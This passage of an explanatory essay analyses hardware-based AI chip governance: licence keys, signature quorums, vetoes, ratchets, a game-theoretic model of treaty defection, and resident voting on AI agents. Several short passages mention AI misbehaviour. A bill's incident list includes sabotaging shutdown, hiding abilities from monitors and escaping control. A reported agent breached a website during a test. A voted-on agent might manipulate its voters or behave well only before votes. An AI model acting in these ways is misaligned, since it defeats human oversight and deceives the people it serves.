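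Rohlf was responding to reports by RAND and by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, cites a more hopeful precedent, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which protects secrets on the phone and has largely resisted attack. Rohlf answers that a state trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones. That seems right, although the controls could still be useful if they made large-scale smuggling expensive. Rohlf also objects that an adversary can avoid the restriction by using any equally powerful chip without it, and China is investing heavily in making its own. If China succeeds, the restriction might still apply to users such as a hospital in Brazil after the Chinese army has escaped it.

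### The government where the chip is used

A licence key held by the local government would remove the fear that someone abroad could switch off the chips. It would also put licensing decisions closer to the people they affect. A regulator in Brasília is more likely than one in Washington to know that a Brazilian hospital depends on a particular data centre, and the hospital can challenge the decision in its own courts and language. The local government already has authority over the building, its electricity supply and the people who work there, so its inspectors can check what the chips report.

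A single keyholder suits domestic rules, such as a national cap on training. It fails when the keyholder is the government that others want to restrain. The United States would gain nothing from an export control if China could renew the licences of smuggled chips. In a treaty that capped training, a state with the only key to its own chips could license a secret training run, and the other members would have to detect it some other way.

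Chips also cross borders. If a Malaysian company sells 1,000 GPUs to a company in Brazil, someone has to switch them from Malaysia's key to Brazil's. Whoever can do that can choose the keyholders, so the local government no longer has sole control. If the public key is part of the circuitry, nobody can make the switch, and the Brazilian buyer will need Malaysia's permission for as long as it uses the chips. Every government would also have to guard its own key, and smugglers would look for the government with the weakest security.

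A state with its own chip industry can avoid these problems by making both the chips and the keys. Geopolitechs reports that ten days before the NVIDIA summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested using domestic chips and operating systems in important confidential posts.

### Control of computing and authoritarian rule

Some critics of strict compute controls fear what governments would do with them at home. Strictly limiting the world's AI chips would require severe powers over a resource on which much of the economy depends. A government that was already weakening its courts and elections could use those powers to stay in office permanently. The critics therefore argue that the means of delaying AI can be dangerous too, whereas people who want to slow AI down often describe a choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a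 delay with very little downside.

Controlling AI chips may require more surveillance than controlling uranium, which supporters sometimes cite as something governments control without becoming tyrannical. Large quantities of uranium have few uses besides bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore the people who use the electricity. AI chips have thousands of harmless uses, so an authority looking for the dangerous ones may have to inspect everyone's work. A cap on training compute partly avoids this problem, because a chip can count its operations without revealing their purpose. An authority that wanted to control what people do with smaller models would have to look more closely.

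CNAS says that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. FlexHEG's designers add that they mean to govern only frontier AI, and Aarne and Petrie argue that a government determined to watch its people can already do so. These are good replies to concerns about chips that only report information, but they are weaker when one government can refuse a licence, because the owner may know exactly how the chip works and still be unable to use it.

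A government can already send the police into a data centre or cut off its electricity. But police officers and engineers have to carry out such orders, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. With a licence key, one official can stop the chips by not renewing their licence. Suppose that a month before an election, the licensing office lets the licence lapse for a cloud company that serves several opposition newspapers, and blames a backlog. The company has no order to show a judge, and by the time it has proved that the backlog was a pretext, the election may be over. The key would also let the government stop chips in data centres abroad, where it has no police.

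### What the shutdown bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give the government a similar power over AI companies, but with conditions. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop the system from answering or shut it down.

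The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
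- It behaves in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It escapes control, for instance by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident, so throttling a system might be enough. The company must preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. It then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

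These are imperfect protections. The official who issued the order also decides the first appeal, and a system can pursue an unintended goal in quite trivial ways. The bill also sets no date on which an order expires. But a licence key has none of these protections unless somebody adds them:

| Question | Order under the *AI Kill Switch Act* | Licence key with no added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Whoever holds the key |
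| On what finding? | That a covered incident has occurred | None |
| How far can it go? | As far as is proportionate to the incident | As far as the chip's design allows |
| Who carries it out? | The company, which risks fines of up to $20 million a day if it refuses | The chip |
| What happens if officials do nothing? | The AI system keeps running | The chip slows down or stops when its licence expires |
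| Who has to hear about it? | The company, its users and Congress | Nobody |
| What appeal is there? | To the Secretary, then to a federal court | None |

The licence key has a wider reach than Lieu and Moran's bill. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The bill might therefore not have applied to the case that prompted it. A licence would cover the chips whatever model they ran, though refusing it would also stop all other work on those chips. Refusing it would work even if the company ignored an order and paid the fines of $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30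 days.

Licences are a slow way to stop a chip in an emergency. If each one lasts 30 days, a chip will on average have 15 days left when the authority decides to stop it. By contrast, a company that obeys an order to shut down its model can do so at once. The authority could shorten the delay by issuing licences twice a day, but then a 12-hour failure of its own computers would stop every chip it licensed.

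Short licences also leave no time for an appeal. Under the bill's timetable, a company might wait seven days for the Secretary's answer, take two to file its request and wait five more for the decision. A licensing law with the same timetable would have to make the authority announce a refusal, with reasons, at least a week before the old licence expired. Keeping the chips running until a court had ruled would require much longer notice. It would be better to use orders for emergencies and require the authority to renew a company's licence unless the company had defied an order.

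Even with such a law, the chip would check only for a signature. A judge who found that the authority had wrongly refused a licence could order it to sign a new one, but could not restart the chips if the authority delayed or had lost the key.

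## Shared keys: quorums, vetoes and limits on future rules

A chip that accepts signatures from several parties depends less on any one of them. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor that controls the AI chip would install new rules only if enough named parties had signed them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the proposal, included such a quorum so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions.

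### Counting signatures

Under *k*-of-*n* approval, a change takes effect when any *k* of *n* named keyholders sign it. The guarantee processor stores a list of the *n* keyholders and their public keys. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure for checking an update:

1. The processor computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes the first signature and skips it if the signer is not on the list or has already counted.
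3. It checks the signature with that signer's public key. If the signature is valid, the count goes up by one.
4. It moves on to the next signature and accepts the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

Without the check for repeated signers, one keyholder could sign seven times and pass for seven.

The same rule determines how many keyholders can block a change. If *b* of them refuse, *n* − *b* are left to sign, and the update fails when *n* − *b* is less than *k*. The smallest number that can block is therefore *n* − *k* + 1. With ten keyholders and seven signatures needed, four can block. Three can't, because the other seven are enough. (Aarne and Petrie put the number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

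To rewrite the rules in this example, a thief would have to steal seven keys. But a lost key acts as a permanent refusal, so if four keyholders lose theirs, nobody can change the rules again. Raising *k* to nine would make theft harder, but then losing two keys would be enough to make the rules permanent. This is a real danger over the life of a chip, because at least one PC maker has reportedly lost the key at the top of its hierarchy. The 2024 report left stolen and deleted keys as an open problem.

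The number of signatures required could vary with the type of change. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need only a small majority. If seven of ten keyholders could also change the list of keyholders, they could remove the other three. Lasting protection for the minority would require every keyholder to sign changes to the list, but then losing a single key would make the list permanent.

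Petrie's embedded off-switch has a public key built into its circuitry, and Petrie mentions that its licences could require consent from several independent bodies. Each body could have its own key that the circuits check. Alternatively, the bodies could secure a single private key so that none of them can use it alone, as is already done to protect part of the internet.

### The internet's root key

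The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that an attacker can't substitute a false address. The signatures form a chain that leads back to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant hardware. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), these devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

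ICANN cannot use the root key without people from outside the organisation. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that three of seven "crypto officers" must supply their credentials. Recovering certain master material takes five of another seven people, who hold recovery shares. Other staff control access to the safes and the hardware, so three conspiring officers could not sign anything by themselves.

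IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, names all these people in *Trusted Community Representatives*. Each of the two sites has seven officers, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that prepares the material for signing, may serve. The recovery shareholders are from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States, which has two. Recovery takes five of the seven shares, so any three shareholders could block it, but the two Americans could neither recover the key nor block its recovery by themselves.

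The root key has a quarterly schedule much like the one flexHEG's designers suggest for updates. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that each ceremony produces signatures for the next calendar quarter. External auditors attend, and IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs on its *DNSSEC Information* page. This openness matters as much as the number of officers, because a chip can count signatures but can't detect whether the signers have also signed something else in secret.

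Even here, changing a key is slow. According to a crypto officer's account in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, ICANN published a new root key in February 2025, and after a month's wait about 90% of resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, had accepted it. The organisers also had to plan for withdrawing the new key in an emergency. If 90% of 100,000 AI chips had accepted a new keyholder, that keyholder's licences would still not work on the other 10,000.

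The precedent is encouraging about the mechanics of shared custody but offers little evidence about its politics. Nearly everyone wants the root signatures to appear on time, and a crypto officer gains nothing by refusing to take part, whereas a state may gain a great deal by holding up the rules for AI. Governments could appoint several independent people to cast their votes, but Aarne and Petrie expect that states would press their representatives to vote as a bloc.

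### Votes or vetoes

Aarne and Petrie's preferred design requires all of a set of *approvers* to sign every change (*k* equals *n*), so any one of them can block it. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and smaller states might share one approver's seat. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when assembling it, so governments would have to agree on the list before the chips existed. They may have little time to agree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the necessary hardware will take years to develop and deploy, and that the present concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes such schemes practicable, may not last that long.

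A veto protects an approver from the others. If any seven of ten votes can change the rules, states that together hold seven votes can agree on a rule that slows down the chips or models that one rival mainly uses. They could also threaten such a rule to make the leading AI developer share its technology. A state needs four of the ten votes to block such a rule on its own. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, whatever the system is called. Some multinational companies might also have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

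When rules need unanimous approval, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict they can be. Suppose there is no cap on training runs yet, and three approvers want one set at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. Each would accept a looser cap than it wants, since that is better than none, but would refuse a stricter one. The lowest cap that all three will sign is 10²⁷. If two signatures were enough, the two more cautious approvers could set it at 10²⁶. Adding approvers makes this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one that will accept hardly any restriction. It also makes agreement slower.

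Once the cap exists, the advantage shifts to the most cautious approver, who can veto any increase even if everyone else thinks the cap is no longer needed. A veto favours whoever prefers the outcome that applies when the approvers disagree, which here means keeping the cap.

Aarne and Petrie point out that letting a majority overrule one powerful state could prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that states might accept the arrangement if they didn't know which of them would be overruled. Such acceptance seems unlikely while two countries are so far ahead of the rest in AI, because both can guess that it would be one of them.

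### Three approvers and a three-month deadline

Aarne and Petrie would make owners install stricter rules by giving each version of the rules a *lifetime*, after which the chip locks unless it has a newer one. The lifetime might be one month for the first devices, while engineers were still finding faults, and later three months or more. They considered voluntary updates, with owners attesting to the version they were running. But a state could then wait until everyone else had installed a stricter version, and for a while only its own chips could break the new rules.

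How long a permission lasts depends on how the chip measures time. A chip with a secure clock locks on a fixed date, but one that counts its operating cycles locks only after a certain amount of use, so its owner could leave it idle and save the old permission for later. With a 90-day allowance, a chip that had sat in a warehouse for two years could still run for 90 days under rules that everyone else had abandoned.

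A deadline also means that every chip stops if the approvers can't agree on new rules, whereas without one the old rules would continue. To prevent a shutdown, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the old version without changing it.

Suppose A, B and C are the approvers. The current rules cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations and expire on 1 April. Changing the rules requires all three signatures, while extending them by three months requires any two.

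In March, A and C propose lowering the cap to 10²⁵, and B refuses to sign. A and C then sign an extension, which keeps the chips running under the old cap until 1 July. By refusing to sign, B can block the lower cap but can't shut down the chips. Without the extension rule, B could have demanded almost anything in return for its signature on 31 March. This would be especially dangerous if B had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, because B would then benefit if everyone else's chips locked.

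Now suppose that A and B want C to hand over its best AI model. They can't impose a hostile rule on C, because a change needs C's signature, but they can refuse to sign any change or extension. C can't produce a second signature alone, so all the chips stop on 1 April. A and B would be harmed too, because their own chips would stop, but they might carry out the threat if C depended on these chips much more than they did. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, for instance as a way for weaker states to get a fairer share of AI's benefits or to insist on more safety.

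Letting one approver sign an extension would end this threat but make cheating easier. Suppose all three agree in March to lower the cap to 10²⁵. C installs the new rules in its known data centres but holds back 5,000 chips and secretly signs an extension of the old rules for them. Those chips need only one valid signature and cannot detect that a newer version exists, so they go on training up to the old cap of 10²⁶. C has to hold them back from the start, because rollback protection would stop a chip from returning to the old rules once it had installed the new ones.

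No threshold for extensions prevents both abuses:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to extend the old rules secretly | Approvers needed to let every chip stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

With *n* approvers, the last two columns add up to *n* + 1, so changing the threshold makes one abuse harder and the other easier. Making both harder requires a larger group. With five approvers and a threshold of three, either abuse takes three of them. But a larger group also has more vetoes over changes, which leads to weaker rules.

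Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences against secret extensions. One is to have every chip attest to the version it is running. This would expose C's 5,000 chips if the others knew where they were, but C could claim to have lost them in transit. The approvers might then agree not to license any missing chip, so that any chip really lost would be useless to whoever found it. The approvers would have to prove that none of them had signed a licence for a missing chip. It is easy to show that a signature exists, because anyone can check it, but Aarne and Petrie think that showing none exists would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

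The other defence is to keep each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. That processor would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two versions with overlapping lifetimes. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The hard part would be persuading the other approvers that no copy of the key existed outside the processor, since anyone holding a copy could sign whatever they liked.

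Some people might prefer to leave out the extension and let any approver stop the chips. If AI could endanger everyone, perhaps its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible if the veto covered chips used for research but not those running finished models. A dispute between governments would then delay the next model without shutting down the one a hospital already uses. The hospital would need a guarantee of continued use that no keyholder could revoke.

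### What no keyholder could take away

A *baseline ruleset* is a minimum level of computing that the chip always allows, even when its licence or its latest rules have expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world. It might also allow particular programs that an authority has irrevocably approved, such as a model known to be safe.

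Suppose the baseline allows clusters of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Such a cluster would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it would be of little use for exceeding a cap at that level, but it could serve a university or a hospital well. An authority could not use the chips to suppress a small model. States might also be more willing to give up their vetoes, since a state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, however generous the baseline was for everything else.

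The level is difficult to choose because raising it strengthens the guarantee but makes the rules less restrictive. The more serious problem is that nobody can force an owner to repair a permanent baseline. For example, a fault might allow 100 of those small clusters to exchange data without a speed limit. Together, their 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The keyholders could publish a repair, but the owners who most wanted to exploit the fault would decline to install it. An irrevocable approval has the same drawback if someone later discovers that the approved model is dangerous.

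Keyholders could go further and adopt *rules about future rules*, which would make the chip reject certain kinds of update no matter who had signed them. This would reassure a state that feared being outvoted. But it is hard to write such a rule in a form that a chip can check. "No future rule may disadvantage a particular state" is clear enough to a diplomat, but the processor could detect only that an update halves the speed of one type of chip, not which country owns most of those chips. A narrower rule, such as one that required the same cap for every chip, would be easy to check but also easy to get around. The part of the firmware that enforced the rule would also have to be unchangeable, so any mistake in it would be permanent.

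A *ratchet* is a simpler rule of this kind that lets restrictions only loosen over time. For a training cap, the chip could refuse any new cap lower than the old one. Keyholders could get nearly the same effect by making updates optional, because owners would then install only the versions that gave them more freedom. Buyers would know from the start the strictest restrictions they could face, and nobody could later require the chips to report to the authorities.

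But a ratchet would prevent keyholders from tightening the rules if a new danger appeared, and with voluntary updates they couldn't make owners install a security patch. Even a fixed cap would weaken as training methods improved. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halved each year, after three years a cap of 10²⁵ operations would allow abilities that had once required 8 × 10²⁵.

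Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could suit one situation. After a major accident, governments might agree that advanced AI was dangerous without knowing how dangerous. They could then ban all large workloads on new chips and add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. The new chips might run only approved models at first, with research moving onto them later. This would be a severe start, though existing chips would initially have no such limits. The first ban would also have to be strict enough, because the keyholders could not tighten it later.

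### When would a state break the agreement?

All these arrangements assume that the states involved go on obeying the chips' rules. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model from game theory to ask when that would be in a state's interest. Two states have agreed to limit AI, and each can cooperate or secretly defect. If one defects and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race. The model has four quantities:

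- Cooperation is worth 1 to each state.
- Winning the race is worth *U(W)*. Losing it is worth 0.
- *P(doom)* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, which is also worth 0.
- *P(W|D)* is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe.

A state that defects gets something only if there is no catastrophe and it wins. Defection therefore fails to pay when

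*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set *U(W)* at 1.5 and *P(doom)* at 0.1, so the condition becomes 1.35 × *P(W|D)* < 1, and *P(W|D)* must be below 0.74. A state that expected a 60% chance of winning would value defection at 0.81 and stay in the agreement, while one that expected 80% would value it at 1.08 and defect. Quick detection keeps a defector's chance of winning near 50%, because the other state can start racing almost at once.

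The figure of 0.1 comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination. They also give a level of risk above which racing is never worthwhile, even for a state certain to win. They write this threshold as 1/*U(W)*, but the condition above implies 1 − 1/*U(W)*, which is one third when *U(W)* is 1.5.

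#### Why binding rules might be less stable

Aarne and Petrie lean towards thinking that an agreement enforced by the chips would be less stable than one that relies on verification, because of what happens if someone escapes the chips' restrictions. They lean this way even though, under chip enforcement, no state can simply decide to stop complying.

Suppose that B, one of the three approvers, discovers a flaw that frees all its chips from the cap. It begins a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A and C find out and want to lift the cap on their own chips, but that requires a rule change, and B refuses to sign it. A and C can extend the old rules, but those still contain the cap. Until they find a flaw of their own or build chips without the mechanism, only B can train above 10²⁶ operations. If that raises B's chance of winning to 85%, defection is worth 1.15, which gives B a reason to look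 for the flaw in the first place. Under an agreement based on verification, A and C could start their own runs the day they found out.

B can trap the others because it has a veto, which was meant to protect it. If changing the rules took seven of ten votes, B would need at least four to trap the others. The approvers could also agree in advance that any two of them may lift the cap for everyone. Two states could then end the agreement on a false accusation, but the third would also be free of the cap, so the two would gain much less than B does in the example.

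Verification leaves every state with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a dangerous race can begin overnight if the agreement collapses. Binding rules would slow the collapse. They would also be better if a few hours of rule-breaking could give one state a decisive advantage, since detection would come too late. Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in April 2025, but their judgement depends on how quickly a state could turn computing power into military or economic power, and it may become outdated. For now, the hardware also favours verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips should be designed to reveal tampering, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. This standard suits verification better than it suits binding rules.

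#### How much the model can bear

The result depends heavily on *U(W)*, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that are content with what they have and states that always want more. They suggest values from 2 to 10 for the second kind. With a value of 4 and the same 10% risk of catastrophe, the threshold falls to 0.28, and defection would be worthwhile even for a state with no head start.

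In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold would drop from 0.74 to 0.68, because a failed gamble would be less bad. They also accept that a very large lead would let a state slow down and take precautions, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe and make defection more attractive.

The condition also identifies a state's best choice only if that state is sure the other will cooperate. Suppose the first to defect has a 70% chance of winning. Defecting is worth 0.945, slightly less than cooperating. But a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets only 1.35 × 0.3, or about 0.41. On these numbers, a state that saw more than a 9% chance of being betrayed would do better to defect first. So although the agreement is stable in the model's sense, a few missing chips or one refused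 inspection might be enough to end it. Attestation is valuable even when it reveals no cheating, because it keeps suspicion low.

Finally, the two states start out equal in the model, but real states may not. Assuming that *U(W)* is 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%. If concessions from the trailing state raised the value of cooperation to the leader from 1 to 1.2, the leader would join even at a 10% risk, since defecting at that risk is worth 1.08. Although the 0.74 is only an illustration, these criticisms don't undermine Aarne and Petrie's general point that fast detection and a shared fear of catastrophe both make agreements easier to keep.

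### Letting affected people decide

The voters described so far are all states or large organisations. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving a vote to the people an AI system affects. The design covers AI agents already in use, such as one that allocates electricity for a city. At regular intervals, residents would contribute a special currency to authorise the agent or to halt it, and the result would determine how much computing it received.

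Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 each score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, and one objector who gives 36 scores 6² = 36. The agent gets permission because its support is broader, even though the objector gave more than the supporters' combined 20. If the agent is refused permission, everyone gets their contribution back.

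The agent needs a larger lead to start than to keep running, so that small shifts in opinion don't switch it on and off. Suppose it needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. If the score is 100 in favor and 36 against, it starts. If one supporter drops out, the score in favor falls to 64 and the lead to 28, so it keeps running. If a second drops out, the two sides are level at 36 and it stops.

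A successful vote produces a signed licence that names the model, a computing budget and an expiry date. The chip counts down the budget offline and halts when none is left. More support brings a larger budget, up to a safety ceiling that voters can't raise. The company running the agent also posts a bond, which it forfeits to objectors if a review finds that the agent has harmed them. In return, the company can lose no more than the bond while it stays within the licence. People who are harmed but never contributed to the objecting side get nothing, which seems unfair to anyone who hadn't heard about the vote.

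The formula works only if each participant is a real and separate person. The objector could win by dividing the same 36 among four false identities, which would score (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)² = 144. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. Wealth still matters, since a single objector who gave 144 would also win. Low turnout could leave the decision to a small, unrepresentative group.

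People, not the chip, have to decide whether the agent did any harm. For Chandra and colleagues, the most important problem is that the agent might influence its own voters. It could persuade them, organise false support or behave especially well before each vote. They offer some safeguards, such as basing compensation on verified outcomes rather than opinion, but no solution.

Even with a vote, someone has to turn the score into a signature, and whoever has the signing key could ignore the score. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent. They also exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the vote, because a community can't vote to undo it. Such harm has to be covered by the safety ceiling, which somebody outside the vote sets. A cap on the largest training runs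 would be part of that ceiling, so voters could at most decide which ordinary AI agents run under it.
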